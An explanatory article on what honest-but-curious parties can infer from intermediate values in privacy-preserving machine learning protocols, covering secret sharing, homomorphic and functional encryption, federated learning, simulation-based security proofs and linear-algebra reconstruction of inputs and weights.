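# What an honest-but-curious adversary can learn from intermediate values in privacy-preserving machine learning

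## What an honest-but-curious party sees

Privacy-preserving machine learning is a group of techniques for training or using a model on data that its owners do not want to reveal. For example, a hospital may want a diagnosis from a technology company's model without sending the company a patient's record, while the company would rather not send the hospital its model. A suitable cryptographic protocol, which is a fixed list of the computations each party performs and the messages they exchange, lets them compute the diagnosis together without revealing the record or the model to each other.

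Privacy-preserving protocols are usually designed to guard against an honest-but-curious adversary, also called semi-honest or passive. This is a participant who carries out every step correctly and then tries to learn as much as possible from what it received. *Modelling and Automatically Analysing Privacy Properties for Honest-but-Curious Adversaries*, by Paverd, Martin and Brown, defines it as a legitimate participant who "will not deviate from the defined protocol" and who works only with messages addressed to it. Their example is an energy supplier that receives a household's smart-meter readings every 15 or 30 minutes. Regulation, audits and concern for its reputation keep the supplier from cheating, but it can still examine the readings, which may show a good deal about how the residents live.

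An honest-but-curious party can learn only from its *view*, which consists of its own input, its own random choices and every message it received during the run. The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* treats colluding parties as a single adversary that pools their views.

A malicious, or active, adversary may depart from the protocol by sending false messages, feeding in corrupted results or stopping halfway, and protecting against it makes a protocol considerably less efficient. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol and only reads the messages it receives. According to the same textbook, this weaker adversary is worth studying because even this level of security is hard to achieve, protocols that achieve it often serve as the base for stronger ones, and some real situations fit the description. For example, a group of participants may all behave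 honestly but be unable to guarantee that nobody will break into their stored records later. An honest-but-curious party can also choose its own input, so a client who sends a model odd or carefully chosen queries is still following the rules. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows its curious client to choose queries in this way.

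Most systems in the field are designed for an honest-but-curious adversary. In *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 systems for running Transformers (the network design behind current language models) on protected data. Of these, 55 assume an honest-but-curious adversary, 4 assume a malicious one, and 3 are unclear. *Towards Zero Rotation and Beyond* (2026), which presents a network design for faster encrypted inference, makes the same assumption and lists GAZELLE, DELPHI, CrypTFlow2, Cheetah and MiniONN among the earlier frameworks that share it. So if a curious participant can work out a secret from its own messages, the secret has leaked to the kind of adversary that most of these systems are meant to stop.

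### Who plays the part

What an honest-but-curious party sees depends on whether the participants are training a model or using one. In *inference*, a trained model processes a new input. Typically, a client has a private input, a server has a private model, and either could be the adversary. The company running the server could search the client's messages for the contents of a prompt or a medical scan, and the client could search the server's messages for the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

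In *training*, the participants produce the weights from data that several of them hold, and the curious party is often a partner company. *CRYPTGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021) describes three organisations that train a model on their joint data without showing each other their inputs, and a variant in which any number of clients leave the work to three independent cloud providers. Its guarantee covers one curious party out of the three. SecureML, a two-server system that Liao, Li and Nadkarni (2024) summarise in *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning*, assumes an adversary who may control any of the clients but at most one of the servers. In other training schemes, a central server called the coordinator collects and combines the participants' contributions, and it too may be curious.

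### Four techniques and what they leave visible

*Secret sharing* splits a number into random-looking parts. Suppose the secret is 9 and everyone counts modulo 100, so 100 wraps round to 0. The owner gives one server a random number, say 37, and gives another server 72. The shares add up to 109, which wraps to 9. The first server learns nothing from its share alone, because 37 was equally likely whatever the secret was. Real systems use a far larger modulus, such as 2<sup>64</sup> in *CRYPTGPU*. Servers can add two shared numbers without communicating, because each adds its own shares. To multiply, they have to exchange messages and reveal some numbers to each other, but only after hiding each one with a fresh random mask. Each server therefore sees only random-looking numbers, provided that the servers don't combine their shares, and whoever receives all the shares at the end gets the output.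 *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) describes a neural network that does its training and inference entirely on shares, so no party sees a plaintext record or intermediate result. This does not protect against what the published output reveals.

*Homomorphic encryption* allows computing on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the secret key can read it. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) works through a small example, a two-layer network with three inputs. The client encrypts its inputs and sends the ciphertext to the server, which holds the weights in plaintext. The server multiplies the ciphertext by each row of weights, adds the encrypted products, and returns an encrypted output for the client to decrypt.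 The server sees only ciphertexts. Because the client holds the key, it can read the output and could read anything else the server sent back, which in some protocols is much more than the final answer.

*Functional encryption* lets a party compute one specific function of encrypted data and read the result in plaintext, while learning nothing else about the data. A trusted authority holds a master key and derives a restricted key from it for each function. Boneh, Sahai and Waters, in *Functional Encryption*, give the example of a key that turns an encrypted image into a cropped version of it. Boneh, in slides also titled *Functional Encryption*, uses a spam filter to compare the technique with homomorphic encryption. A mail server using homomorphic encryption can compute whether a message is spam but cannot read the result, so it can only attach an encrypted tag. If the server has a functional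 key for the spam test, it can read the result and act on it.

The inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries in two lists of numbers, is the most important function for machine learning. *Simple Functional Encryption Schemes for Inner Products* (Abdalla, Bourse and colleagues, 2015) introduced dedicated schemes for it. Each key is tied to one list, such as a set of model weights, and decryption gives the inner product of that list with the encrypted one. The key holder sees that number by design. The data owner also has to trust the authority, since anyone with the master key could derive enough keys to read all the encrypted data.

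In *federated learning*, the training records stay with the participants. Each participant takes the current model, uses its own records to compute how the weights should change, and sends only the result to the coordinator, either as a gradient (a list with one number per weight, giving the direction and size of the change) or as updated weights. The coordinator averages the contributions and sends out the new model, so participants see every version. The basic scheme does not encrypt contributions sent to the coordinator, so the coordinator sees each one in plaintext; extra cryptography can let it receive only the sum. In some schemes there is no coordinator, and participants exchange parameters among themselves. *Private Learning on Networks* (2016) analyses such a scheme under the strong assumption that the curious participant sees every other participant's model parameters at every step.

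In vertical federated learning, organisations hold different features of the same people. For example, a bank may know their incomes and a shop may know their purchases. Neither can compute a prediction for a customer alone, so they have to combine partial results for each record. These may be inner products or residuals (the differences between predictions for training records and their true labels). Depending on the framework, a partner or a coordinator may see some of these results in plaintext.

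### A layer as inner products

The same few kinds of number recur in these protocols because of how a neural network computes. A network is a stack of layers, each made up of neurons. Each neuron has its own list of weights, one for each entry in the layer's input. The neuron's *pre-activation* is the inner product of its weights with the input. (Most networks also add a constant, which makes no substantive difference here.) A non-linear function *f* turns the pre-activation into the neuron's *activation*, which goes on to the next layer. If the rows of a matrix *W* are the neurons' weights and the vector *x* is the input, the layer computes the pre-activations *z* = *Wx* and then the activations *a* = *f*(*z*).

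For example, a layer of two neurons might receive the input (3, 1, 2). Its non-linear function is ReLU, a common choice that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

| Neuron | Weights | Inner product with (3, 1, 2) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, −1, 1) | 6 − 1 + 2 = 7 | 7 |
| Second | (1, 2, −4) | 3 + 2 − 8 = −3 | 0 |

Suppose the last layer has a single neuron with weights (0.5, 4) and no non-linear function. The network's output is then 0.5 × 7 + 4 × 0 = 3.5. The ReLU step in the middle is necessary because two consecutive layers of inner products are equivalent to one, so without it a deep network would be no more capable than a shallow one.

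Transformers follow the same pattern on a much larger scale. Most of their computation is matrix multiplication, which consists of many inner products. Non-linear steps such as softmax, GELU and layer normalisation come between the multiplications. A language model passes one vector per token (a word or piece of a word) from layer to layer, and the vector at a given layer is the token's *hidden state* at that layer.

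An *intermediate value* is any result computed between the inputs and the final output. In the example, these are the pre-activations 7 and −3 and the activations 7 and 0. A *revealed value* is an intermediate value that some party sees in plaintext. Neither a share of the 7 nor the 7 hidden by a random mask counts as revealed, since each looks like noise to the party holding it.

Cryptographers have long treated the intermediate values of a computation as sensitive. In Yao's classic two-party protocol, the participants evaluate an encrypted circuit and learn only the output. Hazay and Lindell (2010), in *Semi-honest Adversaries*, note that the intermediate values stay hidden from both parties, and that seeing them can reveal more than the protocol allows.

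*PINFER* (2019) includes a protocol that works the other way. For each hidden layer, the server computes the inner products under encryption and sends them to the client. The client decrypts them, applies the non-linear function, and returns the re-encrypted results for the next layer. On the small network above, the client would see 7 and −3. If all the neurons in a layer use the same function, the server can also send the numbers in random order. Later systems rely heavily on this permutation defence, or shuffling.

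Designers reveal such values to save time. Li and colleagues explain that a secure protocol for a non-linear function usually takes dozens of rounds of messages, while a client working on plaintext needs only two, however complicated the function. They use the term *linear-only encryption* for systems that protect the inner products and leave the rest in plaintext. But linear layers can also be the bottleneck. Tan and colleagues found that these layers took up most of the computation in an earlier training system that ran on ordinary processors.

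### The two secrets at risk

A revealed value puts different secrets at risk depending on who sees it. If the client sees the 7, it can combine that with its own input, (3, 1, 2), to get an equation for the first neuron's three unknown weights, 3w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃ = 7. If the server sees the 7 instead, as it might if it held a functional key, it can use the weights it knows, (2, −1, 1), to get an equation for the client's three unknown inputs.

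The data owner's input may be a prompt, a patient's record or, in training, a whole table of customers with their labels. The model owner's weights are a commercial asset that may have been expensive to produce. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 49 aim to protect both. Protecting the model generally means protecting only its weights. The architecture, layer dimensions and input length usually remain visible, and in the setting of Li and colleagues both sides must know the architecture to run the protocol.

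One equation in three unknowns can have infinitely many solutions. A real network has far more unknowns, but it also produces far more equations. Evidence on how much these equations reveal comes from both mathematics and empirical work. Security proofs establish limits on what a party can learn beyond what the protocol openly permits, and linear algebra gives the conditions under which inner products determine an unknown list of numbers. Researchers have inspected federated learning frameworks message by message to find the values that participants receive in plaintext. In controlled experiments, they have tried to rebuild training data, prompts and weights from such values and measured how close they came. They have also tested how much recovery the available protections prevent and how much overhead they add.

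## What a security proof promises about intermediate values

A party to a cryptographic protocol may receive millions of numbers in a single run, and a security proof must show that none of them helps it learn something it should not. Cryptographers compare the protocol with an imaginary process that is safe by construction, rather than trying to list every possible attack, which *On the Foundations of Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2019) describes as infeasible and prone to error. In the version in *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2000), the parties do not communicate with each other. Each gives its input to an incorruptible trusted party, who computes the agreed function and gives each party its part of the result. This function, together with a statement of what each party may learn, is the *ideal functionality*. The real protocol is secure if taking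 part in it teaches a party nothing that it could not have learned in the imaginary process.

### The simulation definition

The standard reference for the honest-but-curious case is the chapter on protocols by Goldreich, in *Foundations of Cryptography*, and Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, works through the definition in detail. Suppose the first party holds *x*, the second holds *y*, and the functionality *f* returns *f*₁(*x*, *y*) to the first and *f*₂(*x*, *y*) to the second. The first party's view is

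view₁(*x*, *y*) = (*x*, *r*₁; *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ),

where *r*₁ stands for its random choices and *m*₁ to *m*ₜ are the messages it received. If *f* involves no randomness, the protocol is private when there are two efficient algorithms, the *simulators* *S*₁ and *S*₂, such that for all inputs

*S*₁(*x*, *f*₁(*x*, *y*)) ≈ view₁(*x*, *y*) and *S*₂(*y*, *f*₂(*x*, *y*)) ≈ view₂(*x*, *y*).

The sign ≈ means that any efficient test for telling the two sides apart outputs "real" with almost the same probability on the simulated view as on the real one. The difference must be negligible in the security parameter *n* (roughly, the key length), meaning it shrinks faster than 1/*p*(*n*) for every polynomial *p*. The protocol must also compute *f* correctly, except with negligible probability.

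*S*₁ never receives *y*. If it can still produce a convincing copy of the first party's view, the first party could run *S*₁ itself, using only its own input and result, and obtain messages as informative as the real ones. Goldreich likewise notes in his survey that parties receive additional information during a real run but gain nothing from it, because they can reproduce it themselves.

This can hold even when the parties reveal numbers to each other. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2026), a system for private inference on long documents, uses the standard method for multiplying secret-shared numbers. The client and the server hold shares of *x* and *y*, of two random numbers *a* and *b*, and of the product *c* = *ab*. They reveal α = *x* − *a* and β = *y* − *b* to each other. Each then uses its shares to compute a share of *c* + α*b* + β*a* + αβ, which equals *xy*.

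For example, let all arithmetic be modulo 100, with *x* = 7, *y* = 3, *a* = 58 and *b* = 91. Then *c* is 78, α is 49 and β is 12. The formula gives 78 + 4459 + 696 + 588 = 5821, which wraps to 21, the correct product. Both parties have seen 49 and 12, but neither knows *a* or *b*. Since *a* and *b* were equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so were α and β, whatever *x* and *y* are. A simulator can therefore imitate these messages by drawing two random numbers from that range.

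The simulator's task is different when a protocol shows the client unmasked pre-activations. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the client's input (3, 1, 2) led to the pre-activations 7 and −3 and the output 3.5. If the ideal functionality gives the client only this output, the simulator receives (3, 1, 2) and 3.5 and has to produce a view containing 7 and −3.

Another server might hold a model whose first neuron has weights twice as large, (4, −2, 2), and whose last layer multiplies that neuron's activation by 0.25 instead of 0.5. The client's input and output are unchanged, since 0.25 × 14 is also 3.5, but the client now sees 14 instead of 7. The simulator receives the same information in both cases, so it cannot reproduce both views. So nobody can prove this protocol secure for a functionality that gives the client only the prediction. To get a proof, the designers must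 add the pre-activations to the client's permitted output. The simulator then receives 7 and −3 and copies them into the view.

For functions that involve randomness, the full definition compares the simulated view *together with* both parties' outputs. This rules out the protocol in Lindell's example, where two parties each want an independent random sample of their pooled data but both receive the same sample. Each view is easy to simulate separately because it contains only a random sample, yet each party knows exactly what the other received. Machine learning protocols often need the full definition because any step that returns fresh random shares has a random output.

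### The sum of two numbers

Suppose Alice earns 40,000 and Bob earns 25,000, and they want to know their total without telling each other their salaries. The functionality gives both of them 65,000. Alice can subtract her own salary to find Bob's, and Bob can do the same. No protocol can prevent this, because it would happen even if a trusted party computed the total. The definition therefore does not count it as a breach.

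A protocol can satisfy the definition without using any cryptography. Suppose Alice sends Bob her salary, and Bob replies with the total of their two salaries. Bob's simulator receives his salary, 25,000, and the total, 65,000, and subtracts to get Alice's message, 40,000. Alice's simulator receives the total and copies it as Bob's reply. Both simulated views are identical to the real ones, so the protocol is perfectly secure against honest-but-curious parties, even though Alice sends her salary in plaintext.

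Canetti gives a similar example in which two parties each hold one bit and want to compute the exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. One party sends its bit to the other, which announces the result. This reveals nothing more than the result does, since each party can infer the other's bit from its own bit and the result. Canetti objects that a cheating second party can choose its bit after seeing the first and so control the result. An honest-but-curious party would not do this.

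A security proof limits what a party can learn beyond its permitted output, but not what it can infer from that output. If two people securely compute the sum of their salaries, each can subtract their own salary to find the other's. If a third person joins, each learns only the total of the other two salaries. How much an output reveals depends on what each party already knows and on the function, which the designers choose before the proof begins. CryptoNN, which trains neural networks on data under functional encryption, allows the server to decrypt inner products, so its security claim does not cover what the server can infer from them.

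### Joining secure steps

A neural network can have dozens of layers, and proving a whole inference protocol secure all at once would be very laborious, so designers prove each step secure and then rely on a composition theorem. In Canetti's version, they first write a high-level protocol for the whole task, assuming that a trusted party computes certain simpler functions. They prove this protocol secure in that partly ideal setting, known as the *hybrid model*. They then replace each call to the trusted party with a real protocol that securely computes the same function. The theorem guarantees the resulting protocol is secure for the whole task.

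The theorem covers passive and active adversaries, provided only one of the smaller protocols runs at a time. Canetti concentrates on settings where most parties are honest. For two parties, Lindell states the theorem for malicious adversaries and notes that an equivalent one holds for semi-honest adversaries.

In private inference, the simpler functions might include matrix multiplication and ReLU. If each function takes shares as input and returns fresh shares, each party sees only random-looking numbers between layers, which a simulator can sample on its own. The whole computation is then secure if the protocol for each step is secure. The same reasoning works if values pass between steps as ciphertexts that the party holding them cannot decrypt.

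Suppose the matrix multiplication gives the client its result in plaintext. The protocol for that step may still be secure, since it reveals only its intended output. But the pre-activations are now part of the client's view of the whole computation, and a simulator that knows only the client's input and the final prediction cannot reproduce them. The high-level protocol is therefore not secure if the client is supposed to learn only the prediction, so the theorem cannot be used to show that the full protocol is secure.

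An earlier composition result, by Beaver, stated this condition explicitly. As Canetti summarises it, running secure protocols one after another, with each taking its inputs from the one before, securely computes the combined function "as long as all intermediate results are part of the output". Canetti also proves a more general theorem, that replacing the trusted party with real protocols gives an adversary no new advantage, even if the high-level protocol is not secure. But if the high-level protocol revealed pre-activations before the replacement, it still reveals them afterwards. To judge a system from its secure components, a reader also needs to know in what form values pass between them.

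In principle, designers never have to reveal an intermediate value. Goldreich (2003), in *How to Play any Mental Game*, summarises a theorem he proved with Micali and Wigderson that parties can securely compute any function if all of them are semi-honest. The obstacle is efficiency. Zhu and colleagues keep every activation encrypted or secret-shared, and their system takes 77.3 minutes on one A100 graphics processor to run a 12-layer model on 2,048 tokens.

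### Leakage as output, and leakage as a list

Because the ideal functionality determines what counts as a leak, two systems can satisfy the same security definition but protect very different information. In *ESCAPED*, by Ünal, Akgün and Pfeifer (2020), several hospitals let a third party, called the function-party, train a model on their combined patient data. The hospitals exchange masked versions of their records and send the function-party partial results, from which it obtains the plaintext inner product of every pair of patient records. These inner products form the Gram matrix, which is enough to train kernel-based models because they compare records through their inner products.

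Ünal and colleagues adopt Lindell's simulation approach and state that the function-party learns the inner products "but nothing else". Their proof treats the Gram matrix of these inner products as the permitted final output, although it is an intermediate value for a researcher who wants a trained model. The theorem therefore does not cover what the function-party could work out about patients from the matrix.

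The paper also acknowledges that if the function-party colludes with just one hospital, the two can obtain the inputs of all the others, so the proof assumes no such collusion. The hospitals also send patients' labels in plaintext because Ünal and colleagues do not consider them sensitive. That may be reasonable for some datasets but not others, and a cryptographic proof cannot show whether it is reasonable for a given dataset.

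*FESC* lists its leakage separately from the output. Its ideal functionality gives the client the model's prediction and gives the server nothing. The security theorem then names what else becomes visible:

- a public description of the computation, which includes the model's architecture, the sequence length, the encryption parameters and the schedule of operations;
- the sizes of messages and the timing that follows from the fixed schedule;
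- whether the run was aborted.

The server can therefore tell how long a client's document is, but it sees none of the activations computed from it. The list contains no value computed from the document or the weights, apart from the client's prediction. This is a much stronger guarantee than the one in *ESCAPED*, even though both proofs compare a real view with a simulated one. The guarantee in *FESC* depends on the theorem's assumption that the encryption, the protocols for non-linear functions and the conversions between ciphertexts and shares are all secure.

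A short list of leaked information can still include something sensitive. Decision trees classify a record through a series of tests on its features, with each result determining the next test. *Scalable Private Decision Tree Evaluation with Sublinear Communication* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 protocols for doing this privately, including two of its own, and lists each as leaking the number of nodes in the tree, its depth, or both.

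Bai and colleagues explain why the path through a decision tree, an intermediate value that records each left or right turn, should not be revealed even if the tree and the features are encrypted. The tree's owner can compare two people's paths to tell whether their features fall in the same ranges. A path's length alone can identify it if no other path in the tree has the same length. Earlier designs hid the path by padding the tree with extra nodes and doing the comparisons at every node, which takes a lot of computation for large trees. Bai and colleagues instead use a protocol that fetches each node on the path without revealing which node it is.

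### When decrypted results expose the key

A proof can also be correct without covering how people use a system. The best-known example in this field concerns CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It computes on approximate real numbers, which suits machine learning, and *FESC* is one of many systems that use it.

Homomorphic encryption schemes like CKKS add a small random error to each ciphertext, and their security depends on keeping that error secret. Exact schemes remove the error during decryption, but CKKS leaves it in the result, where it resembles a rounding error. CKKS had a proof of *semantic security*, the standard requirement that a ciphertext reveal nothing about its plaintext. But that definition only covers an adversary who sees ciphertexts but no decrypted results.

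Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that this difference can expose the secret key. A party that follows the protocol but sees both a CKKS ciphertext and its decryption can learn the hidden error and use it to obtain linear equations for the key. Li and Micciancio recovered complete keys in tests on major open-source libraries, including HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE. The computations they tested included means, variances and approximations of the logistic function, all common in machine learning.

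The ideal functionality outputs only the result of the computation, but the party received that result plus an error related to the key. A simulator that knows only the result cannot reproduce that error. With an exact scheme, this problem does not arise as long as decryption is correct, because decryption gives the result alone.

Li and Micciancio proposed a stronger definition in which the adversary also sees decrypted results. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio, Schultz and Sorrell, 2022) then proved that CKKS meets this definition if the key holder adds enough fresh random noise to each result before sharing it, and that substantially less noise would not be enough. The amount needed depends on the largest error the computation could produce, which is usually much larger than the typical error. Guo, Nabokov, Suvanto and Johansson (2024)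 tested the OpenFHE library with noise based on the typical error and recovered the secret key from a single shared result. The repair therefore works only when the noise is based on the worst-case error, which makes the results somewhat less accurate.

The problem does not arise in *FESC*, which uses CKKS, because only the client decrypts the prediction, and the client already owns the key. If the client sent the raw decrypted numbers to the server, the server would have both a ciphertext and its decryption, and the security theorem would no longer cover the exchange.

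### When an optimisation changes the protocol

SIMC is a two-party inference system from 2022 that protects a server's model against malicious clients. It computes non-linear layers with *garbled circuits*, the encrypted circuits of Yao's protocol. Each wire has two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. The client receives one label per wire without knowing which value it represents. SIMC also attaches a scrambled bit to labels so the client can select the right ciphertext to decrypt without learning the value the label represents.

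*CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) says that this design may not be compatible with some later optimisations for garbled circuits. Some remove the bits that SIMC needs, so the client may select the wrong ciphertext. Reusable garbled circuits could instead cause a security problem, because they keep the same labels for many inputs, while an ordinary garbled circuit is used for only one. A client could then compare the bits from different queries, link them to actual values, and possibly learn the inputs and outputs of the non-linear layers.

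Most earlier attempts to extract a model used only its inputs and final outputs, which the functionality reveals anyway. If an adversary also sees the values entering and leaving each layer, recovering the weights becomes a linear regression problem. Fang and colleagues tried this on a fully connected layer of a seven-layer image network, and the mean squared error of the recovered weights and biases stayed below 0.0001.

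This is weaker evidence than the CKKS result. Fang and colleagues describe the incompatibility as a potential issue that appears only with specific optimisations, and their experiment measures how well regression works once the layer values are known. They do not report a deployed version of SIMC that leaks. They also have a reason to look for faults in SIMC, since they present CRISP as a faster replacement. But their more general point is sound, because SIMC's security proof covers the basic protocol, and an engineer who changes how the garbled circuits work needs a new proof, even if the change is meant only to save time.

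Some proofs are wrong, including those for certain protocols that compute scalar products (inner products). Even a correct proof against honest-but-curious parties gives no guarantee once someone stops following the protocol. Lindell illustrates this with oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two bits and a receiver obtains one of them without revealing which. A receiver who generates one of its values in a way the protocol forbids can learn both bits, and the sender cannot detect this.

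Protocols for training models have similar weaknesses. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which a party adds errors of its choice to the products of secret-shared numbers, which nearly all passively secure protocols allow. The party cannot see the numbers it is changing, but in simulations of training it could corrupt the model or cause it to leak private training data, in some cases exactly, with practically no risk of detection. If cheating is this hard to detect, it is much harder to argue, as companies sometimes do, that passive security is sufficient because a partner caught cheating would lose its reputation.

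## What linear algebra shows about revealed inner products

Linear algebra can show how much a party can infer from the inner products it is allowed to see. If the party knows the weights, each inner product gives it a linear equation in the input, and the number of independent equations determines how much of the input remains uncertain.

### From a plane to a point

In the small network from the earlier sections, the client's private input is (3, 1, 2) and the first neuron has weights (2, −1, 1). A server that knows these weights and sees the pre-activation 7 learns that

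2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ = 7.

Infinitely many inputs satisfy this equation, including (0, 0, 7) and (4, 1, 0), and together they form a plane in three-dimensional space. The second neuron has weights (1, 2, −4) and pre-activation −3, so the server also learns that

x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃ = −3.

The two planes meet in a line, made up of the points (3 + 2*t*, 1 + 9*t*, 2 + 5*t*) for every number *t*. Suppose the layer has a third neuron with weights (1, 1, 1) and a pre-activation of 6. A point on the line would give this neuron a pre-activation of 6 + 16*t*, so *t* must be 0 and the input must be (3, 1, 2).

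A third equation does not always help. If the third neuron had weights (3, 1, −3), the sum of the other two neurons' weights, its pre-activation would be 4. The server could have worked that out by adding 7 and −3, so it would still have a line of candidates.

The *rank* *r* of the weight matrix *W* is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. If the input *x* has *n* entries, the inputs that fit the revealed values *z* = *Wx* form a set of *n* − *r* dimensions. When *n* is 3, ranks of 1, 2 and 3 leave a plane, a line and a point. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons leaves at least 900 dimensions undetermined. A layer with at least as many neurons as inputs usually leaves none, which is how researchers have recovered images from decrypted first-layer outputs.

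The same rule applies to a client that knows its inputs and is trying to learn the weights, because *n* independent queries determine a neuron's *n* weights. In training, the equations can also accumulate across rounds, because the weights change while the records stay the same.

Even when the rank is too low to determine the whole input, the inner products may determine part of it. Suppose the server sees only two inner products, 7 for the weights (2, −1, 1) and 4 for the weights (1, −1, 1). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x₁ = 3, so the server learns the first entry exactly, although it learns only that the third entry is one more than the second. This would still be a serious leak if the first entry were a medical test result.

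Prior knowledge can let the server recover the input from even fewer equations. If the server knows that each entry is a whole number from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs, and only 49 of them give the first neuron a pre-activation of 7. On the line left by the first two neurons, all three entries are whole only when *t* is a whole number. The nearest alternatives are (5, 10, 7), which has an entry above 9, and (1, −8, −3), which has negative entries, so two equations are enough to identify the input.

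| Inner products seen | If the entries can be any numbers | If they are whole numbers from 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | All of space | 1,000 candidates |
| 7 | A plane | 49 candidates |
| 7 and −3 | A line | 1 candidate |
| 7, −3 and 6 | A point | 1 candidate |

If the private entries can only be 0 or 1, a single inner product may be enough to recover them all. The weights (1, 2, 4) give a different result for each of the eight possible inputs, so a result of 5 can only come from (1, 0, 1). The weights (1, 1, 1) reveal less, since a result of 2 leaves three candidates. Many private records consist of yes-or-no entries, such as whether a patient has a certain diagnosis or a customer bought a certain product. So although counting equations shows when recovery is certain, having fewer than *n* equations does not show that the data are safe.

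The count also assumes that the party sees exact pre-activations. If it sees the second neuron's value only after ReLU, it sees 0 instead of −3 and learns only that x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃ is not positive. Rounding only turns each plane into a thin slab, and the slabs still meet in a small region unless some weight vector is nearly a linear combination of the others.

### Keys that accumulate in functional encryption

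In functional encryption for inner products, every key gives its holder one exact equation about the plaintext. Abdalla, Catalano and colleagues (2020) point out in *Inner-Product Functional Encryption with Fine-Grained Access Control* that someone with *n* keys can generally recover an entire *n*-entry plaintext. The keys have to be independent, but correct decryptions are enough, so the holder does not need to break the encryption or misuse a key.

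This is consistent with the scheme's proof of security. The usual definition considers an adversary who holds keys for several functions and tries to tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains. The adversary must fail whenever every key gives the same result on both messages. For inner products, the results match when the difference between the messages has an inner product of zero with each key's weights. Once the adversary has *n* independent keys, this is only possible if the two messages are identical. The definition then requires nothing of the scheme, so a scheme can meet it even though someone with those keys can read all the data.

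Abdalla, Catalano and colleagues give the example of a medical database encrypted so that researchers can compute weighted means and other simple statistics. Each key seems harmless on its own, but with many users there may soon be enough different keys to expose the whole database. Some patients may be exposed much earlier. Suppose the database holds the ages of 50 patients, and one key gives the sum of all the ages while another gives the sum for everyone except one patient. Whoever holds both keys can subtract to get that patient's age, even if the authority stops issuing keys at 49.

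Abdalla, Catalano and colleagues think this "fragile and potentially dangerous nature" may explain why functional encryption has found few convincing applications. To address it, they attach an access policy to each ciphertext and a set of attributes to each key. A key gives its inner product only if its attributes satisfy the policy, and otherwise reveals nothing. For example, if a hospital restricted a cancer patient's record to keys for oncology research, only those keys would count towards the *n* that expose it.

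If a data owner encrypts a record for inner products and then encrypts the result under an access policy, a user whose attributes satisfy the policy can remove the outer layer and share the inner ciphertext. Every inner-product key then works on that ciphertext, including keys the policy was supposed to exclude. A separate encrypted copy for each recipient would avoid the problem, but it would take far more space and prevent users from combining data across databases. Abdalla, Catalano and colleagues therefore built schemes that check the policy and compute the inner product in a single step.

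*Decentralized Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Inner-Product Functional Encryption* (2025) presents lattice-based constructions, including a variant that adds noise to the computation. But the access policy in such schemes only reduces the number of keys that work on a given record. Users whose keys satisfy the policy can still collect equations about the record, and *n* independent equations are enough to recover it.

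### Protocols whose masks came off

Functional encryption leaks information through correct results. Several protocols for computing an inner product between two parties instead leaked the inputs through the messages exchanged during the computation. To avoid slow encryption, many of these protocols hid each party's vector by adding random numbers to it.

Goethals, Laur and colleagues examined two of them in *On Private Scalar Product Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*. In their setting, Alice and Bob know about different items in the same set of shopping transactions, and they want to know how often one of Alice's items was bought together with one of Bob's. Each writes a list with a 1 for every transaction that includes their item and a 0 for every other. The inner product of the lists is the number of transactions that include both items.

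In 2002, Vaidya and Clifton proposed a protocol intended to let two parties, Alice and Bob, compute the inner product of their lists without either seeing the other's list. Bob multiplies his list by a matrix that both parties know, then adds random masks. He uses only a few different masks, repeating each one across a block of entries. Because Alice knows the matrix, she can undo the multiplication, which gives her one equation for each of Bob's entries, with the entries and the masks as unknowns.

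There are more unknowns than equations, but most of Bob's entries are 0 because any given item is missing from most transactions. The equation for a 0 entry involves only masks. A few such equations determine all the masks, which then reveal the rest of the list. Goethals and colleagues proved that if Bob's list has *N* entries, of which *s* are 1, and he uses ℓ masks, Alice will learn at least half the list from a single run whenever *N* ≥ (2*s* + 1)ℓ. She will almost certainly learn all of it. For a list of 10,000 transactions with 100 ones, the condition holds for up to 49 masks.

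Bob can also learn Alice's list from repeated runs. Each run with the same list and a new matrix gives him ℓ linear equations about her entries, so after slightly more than *N*/ℓ runs he very probably has enough to solve for all *N*. Data mining increases the risk because the lists for related sets of items often differ in only a few places. Subtracting one of Bob's masked lists from another then leaves a list that is nearly all zeros, which is the easiest kind to recover. The attacks do not work on every pair of lists, but Goethals and colleagues conclude that the protocol is insecure for the task it was designed for.

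The second protocol, which Du and Atallah proposed in 2001, hides Alice's list among random vectors. She splits the list into *d* random-looking vectors that add up to it, and sends Bob each one mixed with *p* − 1 random vectors. To reconstruct the list by guessing, Bob would have to pick the right vector from every group, and there are *p*<sup>*d*</sup> possible combinations. Du and Atallah considered this safe if the number of combinations exceeded 2<sup>80</sup>.

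Bob can avoid guessing by treating this as a linear problem with *pd* unknown coefficients, because he knows that Alice's list is a sum of some of the *pd* vectors he received. With 80 groups of two vectors, there are 2<sup>80</sup> combinations but only 160 unknowns. If Alice's list has at least 32,160 entries and 100 of them are ones, Bob is certain to recover at least half of the list and will very probably recover all of it. Even a dense list is vulnerable if Bob learns slightly more than 160 of its entries from another source, since these are very likely to determine the coefficients and therefore the remaining entries.

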